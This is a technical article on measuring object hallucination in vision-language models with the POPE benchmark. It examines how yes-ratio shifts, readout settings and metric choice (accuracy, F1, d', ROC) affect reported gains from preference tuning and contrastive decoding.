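Published results for the untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B disagree by about ten points on the yes ratio. These are for the random split of COCO, with calculated recall and false-alarm rates where the papers don't give them:

| Source | Yes ratio | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 51.1 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 11.5 | none for POPE |
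| Yin and colleagues | 39.2 | 87.1 | 76.3 | 2.1 | greedy decoding |
| Lee | 40.6 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 2.2 | short-answer suffix, forced choice between yes and no, 16 bits |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 41.1 | 88.3 | 79.4 | 2.9 | greedy decoding, eight-ID readout, 4 bits |

A more recent result is close to the higher figure, which dates from 2023. The unaltered model in Chan and colleagues' 2026 experiments on attention answered yes 49.7% of the time. The popular-split counts in *CAST*, also from 2026, give exactly the same accuracy, F1 and yes ratio as Zhao and colleagues' baseline, so they may be the same result reprinted.

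The discrepancy is more likely to come from the evaluation than from the model. Lee ran the public HA-DPO checkpoint and got a yes ratio of 38.2% on this split, while Zhao and colleagues report 47.1% for their tuned model. The yes ratios of both the tuned and untuned models are about ten points lower in Lee's runs, which we would expect if some shared setting had changed.

Several settings seem unlikely to explain Zhao and colleagues' figures. Sampling moved the yes ratio by only 0.6 points. Lee's 16-bit run, which used a short-answer suffix, and Jayakumar and Thilak's 4-bit run, which had none, differ by only half a point. The two-ID readout gives a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, far from Zhao and colleagues' results. The chat template is a better candidate, since changing it moved LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's recall and false-alarm rate by similar amounts, but that test used a different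 model and 500 adversarial questions.

The available code doesn't settle the matter. LLaVA's run script uses the vicuna_v1 template, while Lee used llava_v1. Zhao and colleagues give decoding settings for image descriptions but not for POPE. Shanghai AI Laboratory says its HA-DPO release includes training data, a DPO framework and a test of sentence-level hallucination, but it lists no POPE settings. To find out, someone would have to run the same checkpoint while changing one setting at a time, starting with the template.

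### Fixing and logging the readout

Most of these problems are easy to prevent if the tester decides how to read the model's answers before looking at any scores. The following procedure extends the checks that Jayakumar and Thilak recommend.

1. Write down the question files, exact prompt, template, image preparation, decoding method, numerical precision, batch size and software versions. Use the same ones for the base and tuned models. (InstructBLIP's adversarial F1 changed by about 0.4 points when Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the run with newer software.)
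2. Look up the IDs for yes and no in the model's own tokenizer.
3. Ask each model 100 questions and list the first tokens of its replies. If a spelling is missing from the lists, add it. If either model starts with a sentence instead of an answer, change the suffix for both models and repeat the check.
4. Run the full test with greedy decoding. For every question, save the label, the first token's ID and text, the full reply, the highest yes score, the highest no score and the final decision.
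5. Score the saved replies from their text too, with a separate category for unclear ones. Read the replies on which the text and the token scores disagree.
6. Count the exact ties and state which answer they get. Publish the records for both models so that others can apply a different readout without running the models again.

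## How accuracy and F1 change when a model says "no" more often

Once a tester has fixed the readout, a lower yes ratio after tuning means that the model itself says "no" more often. Accuracy and F1 both rise if the answers that changed from "yes" to "no" were mostly false alarms, and both fall if they were mostly correct. In a narrow range between these cases, accuracy rises while F1 falls.

### The link between accuracy, yes ratio and F1

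The formulas given earlier express accuracy A, the yes ratio Y and F1 in terms of recall H and the false-alarm rate F. Combining them removes H and F and links the three scores directly:

```
1 - F1 = (1 - H + F) / (1 + H + F) = 2(1 - A) / (1 + 2Y)
F1     = 1 - 2(1 - A) / (1 + 2Y)
```

So on a balanced set, F1 depends only on the error rate and the yes ratio. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives the formula for any mix of labels: 1 − F1 is the error rate divided by the sum of the share of positive items and the share of positive answers.

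We can check the formula with two extreme models, both of which have A = ½. Always answering "yes" (Y = 1) gives an F1 of 66.7%, and always answering "no" (Y = 0) gives an F1 of 0. The always-"no" model has a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0, so the harmonic mean is undefined, but F1 can still be calculated from the four counts, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) note in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

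At a fixed accuracy, F1 rises with the yes ratio. A model with 85% accuracy has an F1 of 83.3% if it says "yes" to 40% of the questions, 85.0% at 50%, and 86.4% at 60%. F1 equals accuracy at a yes ratio of 50%, exceeds it at higher ratios, and falls below it at lower ones. For Phi-3.5-Vision, which leans toward "no", *To See or To Please* reports an accuracy of 87.0%, a yes ratio of 39.0% and an F1 of 85.4% on the random split. The formula gives the same F1.

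POPE's main metric, F1, therefore favours yes answers, and saying "no" more often raises it only if accuracy also rises enough. To keep F1 constant, the error rate has to shrink in proportion to 1 + 2Y, where Y is the yes ratio. If the yes ratio drops from 50% to 40%, errors must fall by a tenth, from 15% to 13.5%, to hold F1 at 85%.

Accuracy and F1 can rank two models in opposite orders when one says yes more often than the other. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the adversarial split of COCO with automatic labels, LLaVA said yes to 99.4% of the questions and got 49.8% right, slightly below chance. MiniGPT-4 got 61.9% right, but LLaVA had the higher F1, 66.4% against 62.7%. Better models show a smaller reversal. On the adversarial split with the original labels, Neuhaus and Hein report that PaliGemma2-10B has higher accuracy than InternVL2.5-26B (86.7% against 84.7%) but a lower F1 (85.5%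 against 85.9%). PaliGemma2-10B says yes to 41.8% of the questions and InternVL2.5-26B to 58.8%.

The formula holds for a single split or for counts pooled over several splits, but not for an average of F1 scores. In Neuhaus and Hein's averages over the three splits, InternVL2.5-26B ranks first by F1 with 90.1%, ahead of Ovis2-8B with 90.0%. Pooling the counts gives InternVL2.5-26B 89.9% and Ovis2-8B 90.0%, so Ovis2-8B ranks first.

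### Which yes answers the model gives up

Suppose tuning changes k answers from "yes" to "no" and leaves the rest the same. If a fraction p of those k answers were about objects that are in the image, the model loses pk correct answers and gains (1 − p)k, so accuracy rises when p is below ½.

For F1, let TP be the number of correct yes answers. Half of F1 is then TP divided by the number of present-object questions plus the number of yes answers. The change takes pk from the top of this fraction and k from the bottom, which raises the fraction only if p is smaller than the fraction itself:

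```
accuracy rises when p < 1/2
F1 rises when       p < F1/2     (F1 before the change)
```

Both conditions are exact, however many answers change. For a model with an F1 of 85%, changing "yes" answers to "no" raises both scores if fewer than 42.5% of the changed answers were about objects in the image, and lowers both if more than 50% were. Between 42.5% and 50%, accuracy rises and F1 falls. This range is wider for models with a lower F1. At an F1 of 70%, it runs from 35% to 50%. When a model changes "no" answers to "yes", accuracy rises if p is above ½, and F1 rises if p is above F1/2. If answers change in both directions, the same rules apply to the net change.

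Suppose a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that objects to which it gives a 40% probability are present 40% of the time. Its accuracy is then highest if it says yes whenever the probability is at least 50%. Lipton and colleagues proved that its F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best F1 it can reach, so this threshold is never above 50%. If the best F1 is 85%, the model should say yes whenever the probability is at least 42.5%, which is a yes/no margin of about −0.3. Their paper also shows that a model with no information maximises its expected F1 by always saying yes.

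Accuracy and F1 diverged in several experiments on LLaVA-1.5. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine ways of correcting the 7B model's answers on the adversarial split. One uses CLIP to estimate how clearly the object is visible, and lowers the model's score for yes when the object seems doubtful. Yin and colleagues instead set the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. They deliberately chose a method with no real merit to show how easily POPE scores rise. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) trained the 7B model further on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble right ones, and tested it on 444 questions per split. The results below are all for the adversarial split. The shares p and the F1 scores in all rows but the first are calculated.

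| Change | Yes ratio | p | F1/2 before | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes scores lowered using CLIP, 7B | 45.2 → 41.0 | 46 | 41 | 83.1 → 83.4 | 82.2 → 81.7 |
| Close answers set to yes, 7B | 42.6 → 50.1 | 50 | 41 | 83.6 → 83.6 | 82.3 → 83.6 |
| Close answers set to yes, 13B | 41.0 → 54.9 | 49 | 41 | 84.3 → 83.9 | 82.7 → 84.7 |
| Visual contrastive decoding, 7B | 42.6 → 53.1 | 42 | 41 | 83.6 → 81.9 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
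| Hard-negative fine-tuning, 7B | 43.0 → 61.7 | 37 | 40 | 81.8 → 77.0 | 80.4 → 79.4 |

In the first row, the model gave 127 fewer yes answers, of which 59 would have been correct and 68 would have been false alarms. This correction beat the baseline on accuracy by only nine answers in 3,000, too few to matter in practice. Jayakumar and Thilak's conclusion that none of their nine corrections beat the baseline is true for F1 but not for accuracy.

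Setting close answers to yes raised the 7B model's F1 by 1.3 points without changing its accuracy. Visual contrastive decoding lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and barely changed F1. A paper that reported only F1 would show a gain from setting close answers to yes and miss the drop in accuracy from contrastive decoding.

One of the nine corrections, a control, lowered the yes score by the same amount on every question, which is equivalent to raising the threshold for a yes answer. Recall fell from 78.3% to 72.5% and precision rose from 86.6% to 92.2%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 83.2%, almost the same as before, while F1 fell by about one point. Together with Yin and colleagues' result for close answers, this suggests that the adversarial accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changes between yes ratios of about 39% and 50%. F1 differs by more than two points over the same range. The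 two teams used different settings, so the comparison is rough.

Giving up some yes answers can help, even though 87% of this model's yes answers on the adversarial split are correct. A higher threshold at first removes a disproportionate number of false alarms, because they tend to have smaller margins than correct yes answers. Jayakumar and Thilak found an average margin of 0.70 for false alarms and 2.07 for correct yes answers.

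The number of false alarms also limits how much accuracy a model can gain by saying "no" more often. In Jayakumar and Thilak's run, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 43 false alarms on the random split, 112 on the popular split and 182 on the adversarial split. Removing all of them without losing any correct "yes" answers would add 1.4, 3.7 and 6.1 points of accuracy, respectively. If a tuned version gains more than that over the same base model, its recall must have risen, so saying "no" more often can't fully explain the gain.

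### One model from a strong yes-lean to a strong no-lean

The next table shows how accuracy and F1 change as a single made-up model says "no" more often. The model has the same margins as the earlier popular-split example (bell curves centred on 2 for present objects and −1 for absent ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5), and only the threshold changes from row to row. Among the answers that changed from "yes" to "no" since the row above, p is the share that were about present objects.

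| Threshold | Yes, object present | Yes, object absent | Yes ratio | p | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1,498 | 1,262 | 92.0 | | 57.9 | 70.3 |
| −1 | 1,466 | 750 | 73.9 | 6 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| −0.25 | 1,400 | 463 | 62.1 | 19 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| 0.2 | 1,327 | 318 | 54.8 | 33 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,262 | 238 | 50.0 | 45 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1.25 | 1,037 | 100 | 37.9 | 62 | 81.2 | 78.6 |
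| 2 | 750 | 34 | 26.1 | 81 | 73.9 | 65.7 |
| 3.5 | 238 | 2 | 8.0 | 94 | 57.9 | 27.4 |

As the model says "no" more often, accuracy and F1 both rise and then fall, with F1 peaking first. Raising the threshold from −1 to 0.2 lowers the yes ratio from 73.9% to 54.8% and raises accuracy by 9.8 points and F1 by 5.5. The model's ability to recognise objects hasn't changed, so testers should worry about this inflation of the scores. Between 0.2 and 0.5, accuracy rises by another half a point, but F1 falls by 0.3. After that, both scores fall. As the yes ratio drops from 50.0% to 37.9%, accuracy falls by 2.9 points and F1 by 5.5.

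Accuracy can also stay the same when a model says "no" much more often. If a model's yes ratio fell from 62.1% to 37.9% while its accuracy stayed at 81.2%, it would have 363 fewer false alarms and 363 more misses, and its F1 would fall by 4.6 points.

Accuracy peaks at a yes ratio of 50% here because the two curves have the same width. Real models may not behave this way. In the CLIP experiment, accuracy rose very slightly as the yes ratio fell from 45.2% to 41.0%, further from 50%. A yes ratio closer to 50% therefore does not always mean higher accuracy, even though half of the correct answers are yes.

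### What other summary metrics reward

Making "no" the positive class reverses F1's bias toward "yes" answers. *Image Tokens Matter* (2025) describes AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, as counting hallucinations as positives, so AMBER's F1 can move in the opposite direction from POPE's when a model says "no" more often.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for yes and for "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on present objects and the share of absent-object questions answered correctly. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between answers and labels, from −1 to 1. On a balanced set they reduce to:

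```
F1 for "no"       = 1 - 2(1 - A) / (3 - 2Y)
macro F1          = 1 - 4(1 - A) / ((1 + 2Y)(3 - 2Y))
balanced accuracy = A
MCC               = (2A - 1) / (2 * sqrt(Y(1 - Y)))
```

The first three columns of scores below are for models with 85% accuracy.

| Metric | Y = 40% | Y = 50% | Y = 60% | Always yes | Rewards at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for yes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 66.7 | more yes answers |
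| F1 for "no" | 86.4 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 0 | more "no" answers |
| Macro F1 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 33.3 | equal numbers of each |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | neither |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 | a lean in either direction |

(The MCC formula gives 0/0 for the always-yes model, and the value 0 is a convention. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on finding influences between artworks, uses the always-yes scores as a lower bound that any useful method should beat.)

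POPE has a fixed number of absent-object questions, so each additional correct "no" on one of them means one fewer false alarm, which F1 takes into account. The well-known complaint in *Evaluation* (2020), that precision, recall and F1 ignore how well a system handles negative examples, is therefore only partly right on POPE. The problem is how F1 weighs false alarms against misses.

Macro F1 does little to correct for a model's lean towards "no". At 85% accuracy, a yes ratio of 40% instead of 50% lowers it by only 0.2 points. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes a second metric with the same name, which first averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The same lean raises this version by 0.7 points, to 85.7%. Opitz found that only about 24% of 42 overview papers for language-processing competitions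 gave a formula for their metric.

Ferrer objects to MCC because it gives lopsided answers higher scores even when the labels are balanced. In one of Ferrer's examples, three systems each get 25% of a balanced set wrong. The system that splits its errors evenly between false alarms and misses has an MCC of 0.50, while the system with only false alarms and the one with only misses both have 0.58. Their F1 scores are 0.75, 0.80, and 0.67, respectively.

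MCC gives a lopsided system a higher score than a balanced one with the same accuracy. This has some justification, since the lopsided system can probably improve by changing its threshold, while the balanced one may already be at its best threshold. But MCC mixes this potential improvement with actual performance in one number. Ferrer recommends setting explicit penalties for misses and false alarms instead. If the two penalties are equal, this is equivalent to using accuracy on POPE.

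Balanced accuracy equals accuracy on the standard POPE test, which has as many "yes" labels as "no" labels. It is useful only when the labels are unequal in number, as they are after Neuhaus and Hein's corrections. Opitz suggests reporting recall for each class when there are few classes. For POPE, these are recall on present objects and, for absent objects, one minus the false-alarm rate. Every metric in the table can be calculated from those two numbers.

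Li and colleagues loosely describe precision as the share of correct answers to questions whose right answer is "yes", and recall as the same share for questions whose right answer is "no". This can cause confusion because these shares are the recalls of the two classes.

InstructBLIP's published scores on the adversarial split are a precision of 67.7%, a recall of 93.3% and an F1 of 78.5%, all by the standard definitions. The model answered 93.3% of the present-object questions and 55.4% of the absent-object questions correctly. A script written from the loose description of F1 would take the harmonic mean of these two percentages, which is 69.5%. It would also give an always-yes model a score of 0 instead of the standard F1 of 66.7%.

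## Telling better recognition from a shifted yes/no threshold

Better recognition widens the gap between a model's yes-over-no margins for present and absent objects, while a greater reluctance to say yes lowers all the margins together. How well a tester can distinguish the two depends on what is available. A published table gives two rates per model. With saved margins, the tester can calculate the results at every threshold, and with access to both models, the tester can compare them at the same yes ratio.

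### Published rates: d' and the criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory for experiments in which people report whether they noticed a faint signal. The theory treats each answer as a comparison between some amount of evidence and a threshold. On POPE, the evidence is the yes/no margin. Suppose the margins for present objects follow one bell curve, the margins for absent objects follow another, and both curves have the same width (the equal-variance assumption). Recall H and the false-alarm rate F then fix the distance between the curves, d', and the position of the threshold, called the criterion c:

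```
d' = z(H) - z(F)
c  = -[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1. A d' of 0 means the model cannot tell present objects from absent ones. The criterion, c, is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves, positive when the model leans toward "no" and negative when it leans toward "yes". With the threshold midway, a d' of 1, 2 or 3 gives an accuracy of 69%, 84% or 93%. In the made-up model whose threshold rose from −2.5 to 3.5, d' is 2.0 in every row while c rises from −2 to 2.

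Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give an example from text-only models that must decide whether a request needs a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini distinguish these requests from others about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool and the other calls it on most examples.

The same method applies to HA-DPO's published recall and false-alarm rates on POPE's popular split. After tuning, d' rose from 2.23 to 2.34 and c from −0.21 to 0.01. If the equal-variance assumption holds, moving the base model's threshold to match the tuned model's yes ratio would have raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 86.7%. The tuned model reached 87.9%, so most of the gain would come from better recognition. A later calculation shows that this conclusion depends heavily on the equal-variance assumption.

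Very low false-alarm rates cause a separate problem, because z(0) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d' to test whether models can recognise individual animals, replaces each rate x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). This keeps d' finite, but it is still unstable, since with 100 absent-object questions, going from no false alarms to one lowers d' by 0.4.

### Saved margins: the ROC curve

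A tester who has saved the margins can try every threshold. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from 0 on both rates, where the model never says yes, to 1 on both, where the model always says yes. Changing the threshold moves the model to a different point on the same curve, while better recognition raises the curve itself.

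The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen present-object question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent-object question, with ties counting as half. One POPE split has 1,500 of each, so the area summarises 2.25 million pairs. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. Adding a constant to every margin does not change the order of the questions, so it does not change the area. The same is true of multiplying every margin by the same positive number, as happens if tuning merely makes a model more confident.

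Researchers who study police lineups have argued over a similar problem. Their traditional measure is the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, explain that this ratio depends on how willing witnesses are to pick anyone. In the made-up popular-split model, the ratio rises from 5.3 to 10.4 as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.25, while the ROC area stays at 0.92. Rotello and Chen recommend the area because base rates and the consequences of errors affect only the choice of threshold.

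The area under the curve also counts thresholds that nobody would use, such as one at which the model says yes to 80% of the absent objects. Two models' curves can cross, with one model better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. Plotting both curves shows whether they cross, and a partial area, for example up to a false-alarm rate of 20%, limits the comparison to the useful range. The margins should come from the readout that Jayakumar and Thilak recommend, which covers every spelling of yes and no.

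### Both models: the yes-matched base

Lee makes a more direct comparison by adding one constant to all of the base model's margins, so that its yes ratio matches the tuned model's, and then comparing the two models' accuracies. The shifted base model has had no preference tuning, so if it scores as well as the tuned model, a change of threshold is enough to explain the tuned model's score.

Matching the yes ratio also removes the disagreements between metrics. If two models have the same yes ratio on a balanced set, the more accurate one must have higher recall and a false-alarm rate that is lower by the same number of points, so it also has higher F1 and d'.

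The procedure, for one POPE split, is:

1. Run both models on the same questions and save the margins.
2. Divide the 500 images at random into halves A and B, keeping all questions about an image together.
3. Count the tuned model's yes answers on half A. Find the constant that gives the base model the same number there.
4. Add that constant to the base model's margins on half B and record its answers.
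5. Swap the halves and repeat. Lee does this for five random divisions and pools the counts from all ten test halves.
6. Compare accuracy, recall and the false-alarm rate, and count the questions on which the two models give the same answer.

Choosing the constant on one set of images and testing it on another keeps the comparison from fitting the noise in one set. The yes ratios on the test halves will then differ slightly, and the tester should report by how much. If tuning only shifted the threshold, the constant should be about the same in the random, popular and adversarial splits. If the constants differ widely, tuning has done something else as well.

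Agreement shows whether the two models make the same mistakes. Their accuracy could be equal even if tuning fixed 100 answers and spoiled 100 others. However, two models that each had a recall of 66.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7% would agree on about 75% of the questions even if their errors were unrelated. For the four preference-tuned checkpoints, Lee found agreement of 94% to 99%, with accuracies within 0.8 points of the yes-matched base.

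The uncertainty of the difference should be estimated by resampling images instead of questions, because the 9,000 COCO questions are far from independent. Questions share photographs, and the splits share their present-object questions. Lee draws images with replacement 1,000 times, uses the same draw for both models, and takes the middle 95% of the accuracy differences. An interval entirely above zero means the tuned model is more accurate than a constant shift of the threshold can explain. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that recognition stayed the same, but its upper end shows the largest improvement consistent with the data.

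The comparison covers only one yes ratio. Shifting the tuned model to the base model's original yes ratio adds a second, and the ROC curves cover the rest. Even a perfect match would show only that moving a threshold gives the same results as tuning, not that tuning works internally by moving one.

### Why d' from one point can mislead

With the yes-matched base, Lee's figures can be used to test d' itself. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 85.1% and a yes ratio of 43.9%. Shifted to the 34.6% yes ratio of the tuned model RLAIF-V, it has an accuracy of about 81.9%. The remaining columns follow from these figures:

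| Base model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 79.0 | 8.8 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| After the constant shift | 66.5 | 2.7 | 2.35 | 0.75 |

The margins are in the same order in both rows, so discrimination hasn't changed, yet d' has gone up by 0.19. RLAIF-V has a d' of 2.32. Someone who saw only the published rates would conclude that tuning had improved recognition, but adding a constant to the margins raises d' slightly more than tuning does.

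Unequal widths explain this. Measure everything in standard deviations of the absent-object curve, and let the present-object curve have its centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold t:

```
z(F) = -t
z(H) = (μ - t) / σ
d'   = μ/σ + t·(1 - 1/σ)
```

If σ is 1, the last term is zero and d' doesn't depend on the threshold. If σ is greater than 1, a stricter threshold gives a higher d'. In Lee's figures, z(H) drops by 0.38 and z(F) by 0.57. The ratio of these drops, 0.67, is the slope of the ROC curve with z on both axes, and it equals 1/σ. The margins for present objects are therefore about 1.5 times as spread out as those for absent objects. The threshold rose by 0.57, so d' rose by 0.57 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.19. The spread may be wider for present objects because they range from a bus filling the frame to a half-hidden spoon.

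The slope is a rough estimate from two points, but a similar pattern appears elsewhere. When Jayakumar and Thilak lowered this model's yes scores by a constant, the changes in recall and precision implied that d' rose from 1.95 to 2.14. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analysed 11 sets of experiments in which people looked for faint gratings or letters. The average σ was 1.4 to 1.5, and d' overstated performance most for people with strict criteria. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions tested with three language models answering factual questions. That study measured evidence differently, so its slopes don't apply to POPE.

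If the slope s is known, a corrected measure called d_a allows for the unequal widths. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to:

```
d_a = sqrt(2 / (1 + s²)) · [z(H) - s·z(F)]
```

With a slope of 0.67, both rows of the table have a d_a of 2.01. They must match because the slope was calculated from those two rows. If RLAIF-V has the same slope, its d_a is 1.99.

Readers of published tables usually don't know the slope, but they can calculate the value it must exceed for the tuned model to lie above the base model's curve. For a tuned model that says "no" more often, this break-even slope is the drop in z(H) divided by the drop in z(F). It is 0.71 for RLAIF-V and 0.58 for HA-DPO's published result. If the base model's slope in the HA-DPO case is 0.67, a constant shift would raise its accuracy from 86.2% to 87.6%, which is most of the rise to 87.9%. Under the equal-variance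 calculation, the threshold accounted for only half a point. The same published rates can therefore support either explanation. A break-even slope of 0.3 would be much better evidence of improved recognition, and one above 1 would be evidence against it even with equal widths.

### A precedent from contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a distorted copy of the image, is one of several contrastive decoding methods. They all run the model a second time on an input altered to encourage hallucination, then add the difference between the two sets of scores to the normal scores. Their developers reported gains on POPE, but later tests traced many of these gains to a shifted yes/no threshold.

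VCD pushes LLaVA-1.5-7B toward yes, which helps where the model leans toward no and hurts where it leans toward yes. To find the cause, Yin and colleagues examined the run with distorted images by itself. On COCO's random split, distortion lowered the yes ratio from 39.2% to 28.2%, so the model was answering "no" more often rather than inventing objects. VCD subtracts this run, which pushes the final answer toward yes whatever is in the picture.

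Deliberately worthless alternatives to VCD did about as well. Changing the answer to yes whenever yes and no were close in probability beat VCD's accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three COCO splits. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question beat VCD in four combinations, tied in one and lost in four.

A threshold shift doesn't explain every gain. VCD includes a filter that removes improbable words, which makes sampled answers more like those from greedy decoding. On GQA images, Yin and colleagues found that the filter alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points and moved the yes ratio by less than one point. A yes-matched comparison is therefore informative only if both models use the same decoding.

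Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the threshold explanation more directly. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on all 9,000 COCO questions, using three contrastive methods: VCD, ICD (which adds a misleading instruction) and SID (which keeps only the least informative parts of the image). For each method, they also replaced the changes it made question by question with a single constant, the average of those changes.

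| Method | Yes ratio | Accuracy | Average change in margin | Accuracy with that constant instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 85.49 | 0 | 85.49 |
| VCD | 48.2 | 85.04 | +1.23 | 86.48 |
| ICD | 40.0 | 85.04 | −0.25 | 84.93 |
| SID | 44.3 | 85.89 | +0.63 | 86.43 |

They then tried adding constants from −6 to 6 to the log-odds of yes. The best constant for the VCD run was +0.84, which counts an answer as yes if the model gives yes at least a 30% probability relative to no. This raised accuracy to 86.86%, with 123 more correct answers than the unaltered model, a larger gain than any of the three methods achieved.

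Bendre and colleagues chose this constant on the same questions they scored it on, which favours it slightly. The averages in the last column don't have this problem because they were chosen without the labels, and two of the three still beat every contrastive method. So for VCD and SID, the variation from question to question lowered accuracy.

They also tested whether VCD pushes false alarms toward "no" more strongly than correct "yes" answers. Ranking answers by the size of the push separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, barely better than chance. An artificial correction designed to target absent objects scored 0.89, so the test could have detected a real effect. Preference tuning changes the model's weights and could well improve the ranking of its margins, so these results don't establish whether it improves recognition. They do show that a POPE gain needs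 to be compared with the effect of a constant shift in the yes/no threshold before anyone credits it to better recognition.

### Whether a better threshold is a real gain

A defender of these methods can reply that wrong answers matter whatever their cause, and that a better threshold reduces them. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) take roughly this view in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*. They treat 50% as the optimal yes ratio and count an average reduction of 8.81% in the distance from it as an improvement, alongside higher accuracy.

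A developer who builds in a better threshold helps chatbot users, most of whom can't add a constant to the model's log-odds themselves. The shift can also extend beyond one test. Dong and colleagues trained language models to imitate versions of themselves with an altered criterion, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks, two of which had no yes/no answers. Discrimination stayed about the same. Accuracy rose where the models had been too reluctant to act and fell where they had been too ready to act.

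But the best threshold depends on what people ask. According to signal detection theory, if both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is:

```
c = ln(share of absent-object questions / share of present-object questions) / d'
```

On POPE, half the questions concern absent objects, so the best c is 0. If nine out of ten of a user's questions concern absent objects and the model's d' is 2, the best c is 1.1. Raising c from 0 to 1.1 increases this user's accuracy from 84% to 93% but lowers the POPE score from 84% to 72%. Always saying "no" would be right 90% of the time for this user. If false alarms do more harm than misses, the best threshold is even stricter. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on judging damage to buildings, describes the opposite case, in which a model scores higher on a test with many badly damaged buildings if it raises the alarm more readily.

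A better threshold therefore supports the claim that a model makes fewer mistakes on questions like POPE's, asked in the same way and with the same share of present objects. It doesn't show that the model sees better or invents fewer objects in its descriptions. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO's random split, but it also raised the share of captions with a false object from 21.6% to 25.4% in Yin and colleagues' caption test with greedy decoding. If shifting the threshold by a constant gives the same POPE score as training, the score isn't a reason to train the model, though training may have other benefits.

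### Models that give no token probabilities

Some companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, without the margins a tester needs to build the yes-matched base exactly. The tester can still get more than one point on the ROC curve in several ways.

The easiest way to shift the base model's threshold is to change the prompt. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" makes a model say yes more often, and asking it to say yes only when certain should make it do so less often. Running the base model with several such prompts gives several pairs of recall and false-alarm rate. If the tuned model's pair falls on the line through them, a threshold shift is enough to explain its result. A prompt may also change how the model interprets the question, so a single prompt is weak evidence.

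The tester can instead ask for an answer on a scale, such as six levels from "certainly absent" to "certainly present". Each of the five boundaries between levels acts as a threshold and gives one point. But the stated levels may be less informative than token probabilities. Cacioli cites earlier research in which probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did.

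Repeated sampling estimates the probability of yes from the share of yes answers, but it takes many calls. In Bendre and colleagues' run, the median margin among yes answers was 3.16, which corresponds to a 96% chance of yes. About half of those questions would average at most one "no" in 25 draws, too few to rank them well. The temperature should stay fixed throughout. Cacioli tested whether raising it works like moving a threshold and found that it also changed measured discrimination, by 0.07 to 0.15 in area under the ROC curve.

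Reversed questions can show whether a model's tendency to answer "no" is only a preference for the word itself. Dong and colleagues asked language models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while one that prefers the word "no" gives that answer to both. In four of the 16 models they tested, the preference for the word explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance. On POPE, the reversed question could be "Is the image free of chairs?" Models may misread such questions more often than the originals, so the tester should first try the reversed questions on photographs where the answer is obvious.

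## Why preference tuning can change how often a model says yes

Most preference data for vision-language models consists of image descriptions and full-sentence answers, while POPE scores only whether the answer is yes or no. Training on such data can still change the yes ratio. The loss acts directly on the words "Yes" and "No" when some pairs are yes/no questions. Pairs of descriptions affect the ratio indirectly, and the evidence for how this works is less complete.

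### What one training pair changes

The DPO loss from the first section can be split into a quantity m, which measures how far the model has moved toward the better reply since training began, and the training step that follows from it:

```
m    = β·[ log p(better)/p0(better) - log p(worse)/p0(worse) ]
loss = -log σ(m)
step = β·σ(-m)·[ gradient of log p(better) - gradient of log p(worse) ]
```

All the probabilities depend on the image as well as the prompt. At the start of training, p and p0 are the same, so m is 0 and σ(−m) is ½ for every pair. All pairs therefore start with the same weight, whether or not the starting model already preferred the better reply.

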